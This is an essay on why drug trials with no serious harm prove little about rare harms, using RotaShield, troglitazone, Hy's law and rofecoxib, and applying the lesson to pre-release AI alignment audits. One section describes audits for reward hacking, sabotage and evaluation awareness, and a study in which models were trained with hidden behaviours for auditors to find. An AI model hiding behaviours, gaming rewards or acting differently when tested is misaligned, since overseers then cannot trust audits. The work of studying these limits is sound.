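# Clean drug trials, later harms, and what they teach about AI audits before release

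## What a drug trial without serious harm shows

A clinical trial tests a medicine in people before a regulator decides whether doctors may prescribe it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides in the United States, and the European Commission decides for most new medicines in the European Union, on the advice of the European Medicines Agency. Regulators usually have data on one or two thousand people when they decide. Millions may take the medicine after approval, many of them older or sicker than anyone in the trials, and some for decades. Some harms therefore become known only after approval, and regulators plan for that.

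Companies that build AI models now work in a similar order. They test a model, publish the results and release it to the public. When they find nothing serious, they face the question of how much a clean result proves, as medicine has for much longer.

### From the first dose to approval

After animal testing, a drug goes through three phases of testing in people. In phase 1, investigators give it to a small group, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose people tolerate and how the body handles it. In phase 2, they give it to patients and look for a first sign of benefit. These trials tend to be short and small, with narrow entry criteria, and they often measure a bodily effect instead of whether patients get better. In phase 3, larger and longer trials compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment. The company then applies for approval. After approval, phase 4 studies address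 remaining questions, and doctors and patients can report suspected harms through reporting systems.

Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013), in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, write that the size of a development programme depends mainly, if not entirely, on the statistical power needed to show that the drug works, and that companies rarely continue trials longer than this requires. Proving benefit takes relatively few patients because benefit is common. Suppose half of patients improve on a drug and 35% improve on placebo. A trial with about 170 patients in each group then has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a difference too large to put down to chance by the usual 5% test. A harm that strikes one patient in a thousand will most likely not occur in any of the 170 who got the drug.

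In the 1990s, regulators and companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant to be used for months or years against a condition that does not threaten life. They did so through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), whose guideline, E1, appeared in Europe as the European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995). The targets are about 1,500 people in all, including those who took the drug only briefly, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. The drafters reasoned that most adverse events (harmful events after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused them) first appear within a few months. They wanted larger numbers where animal data or related drugs suggested late harm, or where the benefit was small. They did not expect trials before approval to characterise events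 rarer than about 1 in 1,000.

The FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) kept these numbers but recommended counting only people who had taken repeated doses towards the 1,500, since liver and blood injuries often do not appear after a single dose. It added that no database compiled before approval could be large enough to detect every safety problem.

Actual programmes come close to the target. Duijnhoven and colleagues counted the people studied for 200 medicines that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for ordinary medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. These counts include anyone who took even a single dose. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) repeats the count for 2011 to 2023 and reports medians of 1,787 and 333. The median for all medicines together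 fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally under 900 from 2017 on, as more approvals went to drugs for rare diseases and narrow groups of patients.

Bouwman and colleagues also report that the share of long-term medicines below the E1 numbers rose from 20% to 46%. The rise seems to come mainly from a change in counting method. They counted medicines with no usable six-month figures, 37% of the total, as falling short, while Duijnhoven and colleagues had assumed that such medicines met the numbers.

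### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes some injury in a fraction p of the people who take it, and nothing else causes that injury. One patient escapes with probability 1 − p. If patients are independent of each other, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n. Now look for the value of p at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

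Under the rule of three, if none of n independent subjects had an event, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to fellow surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications, and recommended it for more than 30 patients. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 100 patients, this is 2.95%, close to the rule's 3%. In E1, the same 3% is the highest yearly rate still plausible when 100 patients go a year without a serious event.

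If a trial has 3,000 patients, well above the usual number, and none of them has the injury, the limit on the injury's rate is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 5,000 of 5 million later users would be injured. With E1's 1,500 patients, the limit is 1 in 500, and as many as 10,000 users could be injured. For an injury that takes a year of treatment to develop, only the 100 long-term patients count, so the limit is 3%, or 150,000 of 5 million long-term users.

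Strictly, the 95% describes how trials would turn out. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, about one in twenty trials of this size would still record no case. Beasley and Tamura's *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards* describes the 95% as the probability that the true rate lies under the limit, an easy misreading. That probability also depends on how plausible a higher rate was before the trial, given what else people know about the drug, such as its chemistry or its effects in animals.

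The limit is also a worst case, not a forecast. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as the best single estimate of the risk when none of n patients has had the event. For 3,000 patients that is 1 in 7,500, or about 670 cases among the 5 million. That is a better forecast than the limit of 5,000 cases, but a regulator who has to know what the trial ruled out needs the limit.

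### What the rule takes for granted

The subjects have to be independent. A trial that measures 300 patients ten times each still has 300 subjects, not 3,000. If a hundred people took pills from the same bad batch, their results are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

The trial patients also have to resemble the later users and take the drug at the same dose. Trials often leave out the very old, people with a second disease and people on other medicines, and the FDA urges companies to include more of them in phase 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups, but it gives much weaker assurance for them. If 150 of the 3,000 patients were over 75, the limit for that group is 1 in 50.

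A trial can also be too short to reveal a harm. European regulators approved ingenol mebutate (Picato), a gel for sun-damaged skin, in 2012. According to Bouwman and colleagues, 1,165 people had used it in the trials, with a longest reported exposure of three days. It left the market in 2020 because it was associated with more skin cancer. By the rule of three, if none of 1,165 patients has a given reaction, the upper limit on its rate is about 1 in 390. That limit may be fair for reactions in the first few days, but it doesn't apply to a cancer that develops later. Watching ten times as many patients for as short a time would hardly have helped.

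Finally, someone has to notice the event and record it. The FDA warns that routine monitoring tends to underestimate or miss effects such as dulled thinking from sedating drugs or sexual problems from antidepressants, because patients do not mention them unless asked. When a study claims to have seen no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends checking how thorough its detection methods were, how many patients it included and how long it followed them. The rule of three uses only the number of patients, so it gives an upper bound of 3/n even when investigators recorded no events because they never asked about them, and in that case the bound is not evidence that the harm is rare.

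### When the harm also happens without the drug

All of this assumed an injury with no other cause. A few real harms are close to that, including the FDA's examples of severe liver-cell injury and aplastic anaemia, in which the bone marrow stops making enough blood cells. Both are so rare in people who do not take the drug that a single clear case, with no other likely explanation, is a warning even without a control group. Heart attacks are different, because many people in any large trial of middle-aged patients will have one anyway. An event's background rate is how often it happens in people who did not take the drug. When that rate is well above zero, investigators cannot rely on a single case and have to compare the rate in people who took the drug with the rate in people who did not.

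*Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes the planning of a safety study of methoxyflurane, an inhaled painkiller for emergencies. If none of 1,250 patients had a liver event, the upper limit on the risk would be 1 in 417. But the planners expected about 16 liver events in a group that size even if the drug caused none. A count of zero was therefore unlikely, so they added control groups.

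Detecting a rise in a harm that also occurs without the drug takes far more patients than detecting a harm that only the drug causes. Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 people without the drug, and the drug doubles that rate. The drug adds one case per thousand users, the same added harm as in the example of the 5 million. If the harm never occurred without the drug, 3,000 patients would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. With the background rate, Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that a trial needs about 23,500 patients in each group, 47,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. No ordinary programme before approval comes near that size. The FDA also points out that most long-term data come from studies with no control group. Slow harms that resemble ordinary illness are often studied this way, even though they need a comparator more than any others.

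When people say that a trial found no serious harm, they may mean that the investigators recorded no events, in which case the rule of three applies, or that both groups had events but the difference was not statistically significant. Both are null results, but they can leave very different amounts of harm possible. A stronger claim is that the investigators ruled out any increase in risk above a stated size, called the risk margin, which they should set before they see the data.

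In a hypothetical trial, 22 of 1,500 patients on a drug have heart attacks, compared with 15 of 1,500 on placebo. The difference is not statistically significant, and a company could truthfully say so. The rate on the drug is 1.47 times the rate on placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.76 to 2.8, so the data are consistent with anything from preventing a quarter of heart attacks to nearly tripling them. Among 5 million users with the same 1% background rate, 50,000 would have a heart attack without the drug. At the upper end of the interval, the drug would add about 90,000 more, eighteen times the worst case from the trial of 3,000 with no events.

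*Statistical significance and its critics* credits Altman and Bland with the standard warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* points out that cutting the number of participants makes a non-significant result more likely without making the two treatments any more alike. Showing that there is no meaningful effect requires a different method, and *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends equivalence tests or confidence intervals. In the heart attack example, the interval excludes a tripling of risk but not a doubling, so a regulator who would refuse a drug that doubled heart attacks still doesn't know whether to refuse this one.

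### Clean tests of AI models

Before releasing an AI model, developers carry out an alignment audit, which checks the model for unwanted goals or behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The developer reports its tests in a system card, published when the model comes out. In its *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model showed "no new concerning alignment properties". According to the card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's assessments look for reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task), the ability to commit sabotage, and evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested), among other things.

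The arithmetic of zero counts also applies to AI red-team tests. Suppose someone is unsure whether a model produces harmful output at a given rate or at half that rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a security company's laboratory, calculates how much a run of 520 test prompts with no harmful output should shift the odds. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, the clean run multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 14. If it is 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.3, and if it is 1 in 10,000, the odds change by less than 3%. As with drug trials, clean tests provide good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones.

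It is less clear that AI developers have an n to use in 3/n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that developers have reported. For one result, OpenAI counted repeated runs of a single task. For another, Anthropic counted tasks, with thirty attempts at each. Neither number can be used as a count of independent trials. A "0%" reported without a denominator may not even mean zero events.

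Researchers cannot plant a known harm in a medicine to see whether the trial staff catch it, but Sheshadri and colleagues did something like this with language models. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an automated investigator look for them. It named the right behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best of the added tools. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the investigator failed to identify one that was present in all the other runs. The investigator ran on a fairly small model, so these rates do not carry over to a developer's full audit.

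After a medicine or a model passes its tests, we still need to ask what harm it could cause, and whether more subjects, a longer wait, a comparison or a closer look would have exposed that harm. Drugs are easier to start with because people have had years to find out what the trials missed.

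## Two harms too rare for the trials: RotaShield and troglitazone

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In the 1990s it put about 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killed about 20. Worldwide, it killed around 600,000 children under five each year. The first rotavirus vaccine in the United States was RotaShield, an oral vaccine from Wyeth, licensed in August 1998. Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999 because it caused a bowel obstruction in roughly one or two of every 10,000 infants who received it.

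Troglitazone (Rezulin), a pill for type 2 diabetes, had a similar history. The FDA approved it in January 1997 based on trials in which no patient's liver failed, and it left the US market in March 2000 after many reports of liver failure. Both harms were too rare to show up in trials of ordinary size. The makers of the next rotavirus vaccines responded by running much larger trials. For liver injury, the FDA instead came to rely on a precursor, a milder and more common event that predicts the fatal one and can show up in a trial of ordinary size.

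### Five cases against one

The obstruction, called intussusception, occurs when one part of the bowel slides into the next, like a closing telescope. Almost all infants recover with prompt treatment, though some need surgery. It also occurs without any vaccine, in 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 3,000 children before their first birthday, according to *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, a history of the case by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

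Before licensing, investigators had recorded five cases of intussusception among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one among 4,633 infants on placebo. These totals pool 27 trials of several candidate rotavirus vaccines, and only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself.

The rate in the vaccine group was 2.3 times the rate in the placebo group, but six cases are too few for that ratio to mean much. The vaccine group contained 68% of the infants, so even if the vaccines had no effect on the bowel, at least five of the six cases would fall in that group 39% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.67, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.26 to about 109, so the trials could not rule out that the vaccines prevented most cases or that they multiplied them a hundredfold.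 The rate among vaccinated infants, about 1 in 2,000, was also within the range CDC gives for the first year of life without the vaccine.

An effect as small as RotaShield's would have been hard to detect in these trials. Murphy, Gargiullo and colleagues (2001), in *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, later estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 infants vaccinated. If all 10,054 infants in the vaccine group had carried that risk, the vaccine would have caused one or two cases, in addition to about two expected from the placebo rate. Among the 7,000 who got RotaShield, the expected number of extra cases is between 0.7 and 1.5, so the chance that the vaccine caused no cases in the trials is between 22% and 48%.

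The timing of the cases was potentially more informative than the totals. One extra case per 10,000 infants is a modest addition to the three to five per 10,000 that occur during the first year of life. But only about 0.2 cases per 10,000 infants occur in a typical two-week period, so if every extra case falls in the two weeks after a dose, the rate in those weeks rises about sixfold. Three of the five trial cases occurred within a week of a dose, but three cases are too few to show a cluster.

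The trials may not have detected the effect that later emerged. The five cases among vaccinated infants all followed the second or third dose. CDC's later investigations found that the risk rose 20- to 30-fold in the two weeks after the first dose, three- to sevenfold after the second and not at all after the third. Some of the five cases were probably coincidence. The review *Rotavirus Vaccines* says the trials hinted at the danger, which may overstate what they showed.

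Despite this result, Wyeth listed intussusception in the package insert as a possible side effect, and the committee that advises CDC on vaccines recommended watching for it after licensing. The national reporting system for vaccine injuries also got a search term for it, according to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*. These preparations proved useful within a year.

### From fifteen reports to a withdrawal

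By 7 July 1999 the reporting system had received 15 cases. Thirteen followed the first dose, and 12 of the infants fell ill within a week of vaccination. Eight needed surgery to free the bowel and one had 18 centimetres of it removed, but all recovered.

Some infants develop intussusception without being vaccinated, so CDC had to judge the 15 reported cases against the number expected by chance. It estimated that number in its July 1999 report, *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses by June, and one week of observation after each dose adds up to about 29,000 years of infant life. Before the vaccine existed, New York hospitals admitted 51 infants per 100,000 each year for intussusception. At that rate, about 15 infants would fall ill in the week after a dose even if the vaccine were harmless. The reports included only 11 such cases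 among infants vaccinated before June, so the raw count showed no excess. But doctors and parents report only some of the cases they see, and CDC did not know what share had been reported.

So CDC turned to two places where staff could count every case, vaccinated or not. At Kaiser Permanente, a health plan in northern California, the rate of intussusception in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants of the same age, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 50. The estimate depended on one infant who fell ill three days after vaccination. In Minnesota, five of 18 infants with intussusception had received the vaccine, all within the previous two weeks. Three fell ill within seven days of a dose, which gave a rate close to Kaiser's.

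None of this was statistically significant. On 16 July, CDC nevertheless advised doctors to postpone the vaccine, and Wyeth stopped shipping it. The three sources agreed, and waiting would do little harm, since the rotavirus season was four to six months away in most of the country and better data were due before then. Instead of relying on an ordinary significance test, which would have led it to let vaccination continue, CDC weighed the harm of pausing a safe vaccine against the harm of continuing an unsafe one, and its decision turned out to be right.

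The better data came from Murphy and colleagues, who had started work on 27 May, after only nine reports. They used a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who already have the illness and find out how many of them had the exposure. To study a 1-in-10,000 harm in a trial, by contrast, researchers have to vaccinate tens of thousands of infants and wait for a handful of cases. Murphy's team found 429 infants with intussusception in 19 states and compared them with 1,763 similar infants without it. The odds of having had a first dose three to 14 days earlier were 21.7 times as high among the sick infants. The team concluded that the vaccine was the cause.

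Wyeth withdrew RotaShield in mid-October 1999, and on 22 October the advisory committee voted to end its recommendation. One reason was that American doctors could prevent most severe complications of rotavirus by giving fluids, so even a small risk from the vaccine was hard to justify. Peter and Myers, in *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines*, summarise a 2001 workshop that put the risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 12,000 and recognised that the acceptable risk differs between countries. In countries where rotavirus kills many children, the same vaccine might have prevented far more deaths than it caused.

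### Trials of 60,000 infants

WBAA (2012), an American public radio station, reported that scientists never worked out why RotaShield caused intussusception, the bowel obstruction. Developers of new rotavirus vaccines therefore had no laboratory test to rule out the problem and had to count cases in trials. Merck tested RotaTeq and GlaxoSmithKline tested Rotarix in more than 60,000 infants each. Results from both trials came out in 2006 and showed that intussusception was about equally common with vaccine and placebo.

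These null results were stronger than RotaShield's, partly because the trials were larger and partly because the investigators knew which harm to look for, roughly when it would occur and how large a risk they had to exclude. According to *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants*, trials of this size should have revealed a risk between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000.

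That is convincing for the upper end of the range but less so for the lower. About half the infants in each trial received the vaccine. Among 30,000 vaccinated infants, a risk of 1 in 4,000 would mean seven or eight extra cases, a gap that would rarely arise by chance when background cases are few. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean three extra cases, and three cases against none, in groups of equal size, gives a p-value of 0.25.

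Both vaccines carry a risk of intussusception too small for these trials to detect. Studies in Australia and Mexico found about a fivefold increase in the first week after vaccination. American researchers then examined 786,725 doses of RotaTeq, 309,844 of them first doses, and found no increase. A later study in three American health plans, *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, covered 507,874 first doses and did find an increase. Yih, in *Rotavirus Vaccination and Intussusception Risk*, put it at about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses, roughly a tenth of RotaShield's risk.

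At that rate, the first American study would have included about five extra cases and the second about eight. With so few extra cases, it's not surprising that two careful studies of the same vaccine disagreed. Estimates from other countries range from 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants for the two vaccines, according to NEJM Clinician. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* notes that studies in sub-Saharan Africa found no increase.

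In a trial with 30,000 vaccinated infants, a risk of 1.5 per 100,000 would be expected to cause about half a case. Even pooled trials are too small to detect such a risk. *Association Between Rotavirus Vaccination and Risk of Intussusception Among Neonates and Infants* combines 25 trials of several rotavirus vaccines, with 200,594 infants in total. Within about a month of vaccination, there were 11 cases in the vaccine groups and nine in the placebo groups. If all the vaccines carried the risk Yih found, the expected excess would be between one and two cases. The pooled result is therefore equally consistent with the small risk that surveillance found and with no risk at all.

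Health authorities kept both vaccines in use because a risk this small is easier to accept than RotaShield's. The large trials had achieved their purpose of showing that the new vaccines did not carry a risk as large as RotaShield's.

### Troglitazone: the warning in the blood tests

The trials of troglitazone were also too small, but they contained a clue to the harm, and RotaShield's may not have. None of the 2,510 patients who took troglitazone before approval had liver failure. By the rule of three, the true rate could still have been as high as 1 in 840, while most drugs withdrawn because of liver damage caused death or a transplant in at most 1 in 10,000 users.

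Blood samples taken during the trials did show signs of liver injury. Liver cells contain an enzyme, alanine aminotransferase (ALT), that leaks into the blood when the cells are injured. The FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance document for companies, reports that 1.9% of patients on troglitazone had ALT above three times the upper limit of normal, compared with 0.3% on placebo. Five patients had levels more than 30 times the limit, and two of them also had jaundice, a yellowing of the skin and eyes.

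Raised ALT alone is a poor guide to whether a drug will cause severe liver injury. Tacrine can raise liver enzymes in as many as half of the patients who take it but does not cause severe injury, and aspirin and statins also raise them. Many livers adapt while the patient keeps taking the drug. Jaundice is a much worse sign. It comes from a buildup of bilirubin, a yellow pigment that the liver normally removes from the blood. The liver has far more capacity to remove bilirubin than it needs, so when bilirubin builds up because liver cells are dying, the damage is already extensive and some patients will not recover.

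The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman had observed that between 10% and 50% of patients with this combination died, in the years before transplants. FDA staff turned his observation into a test for drugs and called it Hy's law. A drug meets it when three things are true:

1. More patients on the drug than on placebo, or on a comparator that does not harm the liver, have enzymes at least three times the upper limit of normal.
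2. At least one patient with raised enzymes also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, with no early sign of a blocked bile duct.
3. Nothing else explains that patient's results, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

The FDA expects at least one death or transplant for every ten such patients. Studies of liver injury in Spain and Sweden, published in 2005, found about that rate among patients with jaundice or raised bilirubin.

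For troglitazone, two cases in 2,510 patients is a rate of about 1 in 1,250. If one such case in ten ends in death or a transplant, the forecast is about 1 liver failure in 12,500 users, or 80 per million. The trial had too few patients to show a liver failure at that rate, but the forecast uses only data that the FDA had before approval.

The forecast is rough because it rests on a count of two, which gives a usual 95% interval for the underlying rate of about 1 in 10,400 to 1 in 350. Multiplying by one tenth gives a liver failure rate of about 1 in 104,000 to 1 in 3,500 users. The predicted rate would be higher if more than one in ten die or need a transplant, as some of Zimmerman's figures suggest.

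The rates estimated after approval fall mostly inside that range. *Evidence-based selection of training compounds for use in the mechanism-based integrated prediction* gives a rate of about 1 reported liver failure in 40,000 patients, which is likely too low because doctors do not report every case. In a diabetes prevention trial that ran after approval, one of 585 patients on troglitazone died of liver failure despite a transplant. The FDA used that trial's data to estimate a rate of severe injury between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 10,000, though one death is weak evidence for a rate. The forecast of 1 in 12,500 lies between the two estimates.

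In the same prevention trial, the milder sign was not enough to reveal the danger. ALT reached three times the upper limit of normal in 4.3% of patients on troglitazone and 3.6% on placebo, a difference few people would have noticed. The clearer warning came from two patients whose levels rose to more than 30 times the limit, one of whom died.

Doctors could in principle have used the blood tests to protect individual patients. Between 1997 and 1999 they received four letters about troglitazone that urged monthly liver tests and careful use. Few followed the advice. In *A Retrospective Review of Thiazolidinediones with Development of a Troglitazone Conversion Protocol*, Lindsey, Graham and McMurphy (2003) checked the records at one veterans' hospital and found that 6% of troglitazone patients had all the recommended follow-up liver tests.

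Even perfect compliance with monthly testing would not have been enough. Among 94 cases of liver failure reported to the FDA, 19 patients went from normal tests to irreversible damage in less than a month, too fast for monthly tests to catch. Hy's law was much more useful for judging the drug than monitoring was for protecting patients. Troglitazone left the market once two drugs of the same class, rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, offered similar benefit with little or no sign of liver damage.

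### What the FDA does with Hy's law

The 2009 guidance treats one Hy's law case in a company's trials as worrying and two as highly predictive of severe liver injury in wider use. Its examples include drugs the FDA rejected and drugs it approved. In the table, the forecast rate of severe liver injury is one tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases.

| Drug | Hy's law cases in trials | Forecast of severe injury | What followed |
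|---|---|---|---|
| Dilevalol (blood pressure) | 2 in about 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 | No US approval; a study in Portugal revealed fatal liver injury |
| Tasosartan (blood pressure) | 1 | None given | The FDA asked for far more patients; the company gave up the drug |
| Bromfenac (pain) | 2 in 1,195 | 1 in 6,000 | Approved in 1997, withdrawn in 1998; liver failure in about 1 in 10,000 |
| Troglitazone (diabetes) | 2 in 2,510 | 1 in 12,500 | Approved in 1997, withdrawn in 2000; estimates from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 40,000 |
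| Ximelagatran (blood clots) | 13 in about 7,000 | 1 in 5,400 | No US approval; withdrawn elsewhere in 2006; at least one death in trials |

The guidance also applies the rule of three to the precursor. If 3,000 closely watched patients have no Hy's law case, the upper limit on the rate of such cases is 1 in 1,000, so the limit for severe injury should be about 1 in 10,000. To reach the same limit by counting liver failures, a company would need 30,000 patients on the drug, about as many as received the vaccine in each of the large rotavirus trials.

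That gain depends on the ratio of one in ten, which comes from patients injured by drugs already in use. A new drug might kill a larger share of the patients who meet Hy's law. When such cases have occurred, the FDA estimates that severe harm will follow at a rate of "at least one-tenth" of theirs, but when there are none, it uses about one tenth to set an upper limit. If the true share were three in ten, a rate of about 1 in 3,300 would still be possible after the same clean trial of 3,000 patients.

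### Where the rule errs

*Biomarkers in DILI* points out that most patients who meet Hy's law recover fully, as a ratio of one in ten implies. The paper also questions the rule's bile duct condition. Doctors check for a blockage by measuring another enzyme, alkaline phosphatase, and a patient with a high level does not count as a Hy's law case. But newer findings suggest that such patients are no safer from liver failure, so the rule may leave out people whose livers are in danger.

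Hy's law has a record that looks better when it is used to judge drugs. The FDA knew of no drug that had Hy's law cases but later proved not to cause severe liver injury in a larger population. But few drugs put the rule to that test, because a drug stopped after two cases is never given to a million people. So we will never know whether tasosartan, for example, was harmless to the liver.

The more dangerous error is to rely too much on a trial that found no warning sign. In short trials of ximelagatran, given around joint replacements, patients on the drug had no more enzyme rises than those on the comparator. The rises appeared in longer trials, typically after one to six months. Bromfenac's short trials also gave little warning, but its longer trials in arthritis showed a risk, so the FDA approved it for short-term use only. Doctors prescribed it to arthritis patients for longer anyway,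 and every severe case came from use beyond the recommended ten days. The longer trials had correctly shown the risk of long-term use, but the FDA had approved the drug on the assumption that nobody would use it that way.

Safety rules in a trial can also keep the precursor from appearing. Investigators often stop the drug when a patient's enzymes rise sharply, which may prevent the bilirubin rise that would have made a Hy's law case. Patients outside the trial may get no blood tests and keep taking the pills, so the more carefully a trial protects its participants, the less we can infer from a clean count about the risk to these patients.

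Hy's law was built on one kind of liver injury and is little help with drugs that cause liver failure in another way or do their damage elsewhere. Fialuridine, an experimental drug, caused only modest acute liver injury while it shut down energy production in cells throughout the body, and several organs failed. Benoxaprofen, an arthritis drug, first blocked the flow of bile, which is grounds for excluding a case under the rule.

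Barbehenn and Wolfe were more optimistic. In *Comments on FDA Draft Guidance for Industry*, written for the American consumer group Public Citizen, they argued that if trials before approval have adequate power and companies follow the guidance, there will be no excuse for liver toxicity to emerge later. Their argument depends heavily on what counts as adequate power. If 1,500 patients, the usual target for a long-term drug, include no Hy's law cases, severe injury could still occur in 1 in 5,000 users. To exclude troglitazone's reported rate of 1 in 40,000, a company would need 12,000 patients, even when using Hy's law cases as a precursor. Bromfenac also shows that a harm can emerge after trials have given a clear warning.

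### A larger test or an earlier sign

Anyone who needs to rule out a harm of about 1 in 10,000 before release can test far more people, or can measure something more common that predicts the harm. Testing more people requires less theory, since the rotavirus investigators only had to recognise a case of intussusception, not know how a vaccine causes it. But the number of people needed rises quickly as the harm gets rarer. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one vaccine-caused case at 1.5 per 100,000, a trial would have to vaccinate 200,000 infants, and it would need many more to distinguish that case from cases that would have happened anyway.

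A precursor makes a small trial far more informative, but only about the harm it predicts, and only if someone has already established the link. The RotaShield trials may have recorded such a precursor. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* notes that infants who received the vaccine had more vomiting, abdominal pain and bloody stools than those who did not, and these are also symptoms of intussusception. But many infants have them for other reasons, and nobody knew how often, if ever, such symptoms after a vaccine progressed to an obstruction. Without that ratio, the trial staff could not use the symptoms to forecast intussusception.

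Zimmerman could estimate the ratio of deaths to jaundice cases because he had seen many patients with jaundice from drugs and knew how many had died. AI developers need a similar record if they want to treat mild misbehaviour in tests as a precursor of grave misbehaviour. They can't compile one until the grave misbehaviour has happened often enough to estimate a ratio, and until then they have to rely on the larger test.

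## Rofecoxib: a common harm the evidence failed to settle for years

Rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller from the American company Merck. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* dates its FDA approval to 20 May 1999. Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. About 80 million people had taken it by then.

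RotaShield and troglitazone caused injuries so uncommon that a modest number of reports was enough to alert people to the problem. Heart attacks, however, are common, and many people who took rofecoxib were old enough that they might have had one anyway. About a year after the drug's approval, Merck had strong evidence from a trial in which patients on rofecoxib had four to five times as many heart attacks as patients on an older painkiller. Doctors, regulators and the company then argued for four years about what the result meant.

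### What the approval trials could show

Older nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block both forms of the enzyme cyclooxygenase. One form, COX-2, promotes pain and inflammation. The other, COX-1, helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, so researchers expected it to relieve pain equally well with less harm to the stomach.

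Both forms of the enzyme also affect clotting. COX-1 produces thromboxane, which makes platelets clump, and COX-2 is the main source of prostacyclin, which keeps them from clumping. A drug that lowers prostacyclin but not thromboxane could make clots more likely. By the end of the 1990s, researchers knew that rofecoxib lowers prostacyclin, but they did not know whether this would harm anyone.

The approval trials showed no sign that rofecoxib caused cardiovascular harm. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) summarises eight of them, with 5,435 osteoarthritis patients. Heart attacks, strokes and other clots were about as common on rofecoxib as on placebo or older NSAIDs. Patients took between 12.5 and 50 mg of rofecoxib a day. Most comparisons with placebo lasted six weeks, and none lasted longer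 than 24 weeks. The year-long trials compared rofecoxib with diclofenac, another NSAID.

These trials were far too small to show whether rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack. In those with usable counts, there were 12 heart attacks among about 4,000 patients. Across Merck's arthritis trials, patients in the comparison groups typically had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). At that rate, a trial needs about 16,000 patient-years in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the heart attack rate.

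The rate was so low partly because few of the patients had a history of heart disease. In Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which provides public insurance for the poor, more than 40% of rofecoxib users had such a history, and heart attacks were eight times as common as in the trials, at 11.6 per 1,000 patient-years. With patients like these, about 2,000 patient-years in each group would have been enough to detect a doubling of the heart attack rate. By enrolling healthier people, Merck tested the drug on patients unlike its later users and needed eight times as many of them to detect the same relative harm.

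### VIGOR: a large difference from the wrong comparator

Merck's next large trial, VIGOR, compared the stomach harms of rofecoxib and naproxen. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues published the results in November 2000 in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*. The trial enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Half took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, and half took 500 mg of naproxen twice a day. Median follow-up was nine months.

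VIGOR was a success for Merck on its main question. Ulcers, bleeding and similar events occurred in 56 patients on rofecoxib and 121 on naproxen. The most serious of these, such as perforations and major bleeds, occurred in 16 and 37 patients respectively. But about 17 patients on rofecoxib (0.4%) had a heart attack, compared with about 4 on naproxen (0.1%). If the two drugs had been equally safe for the heart, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time.

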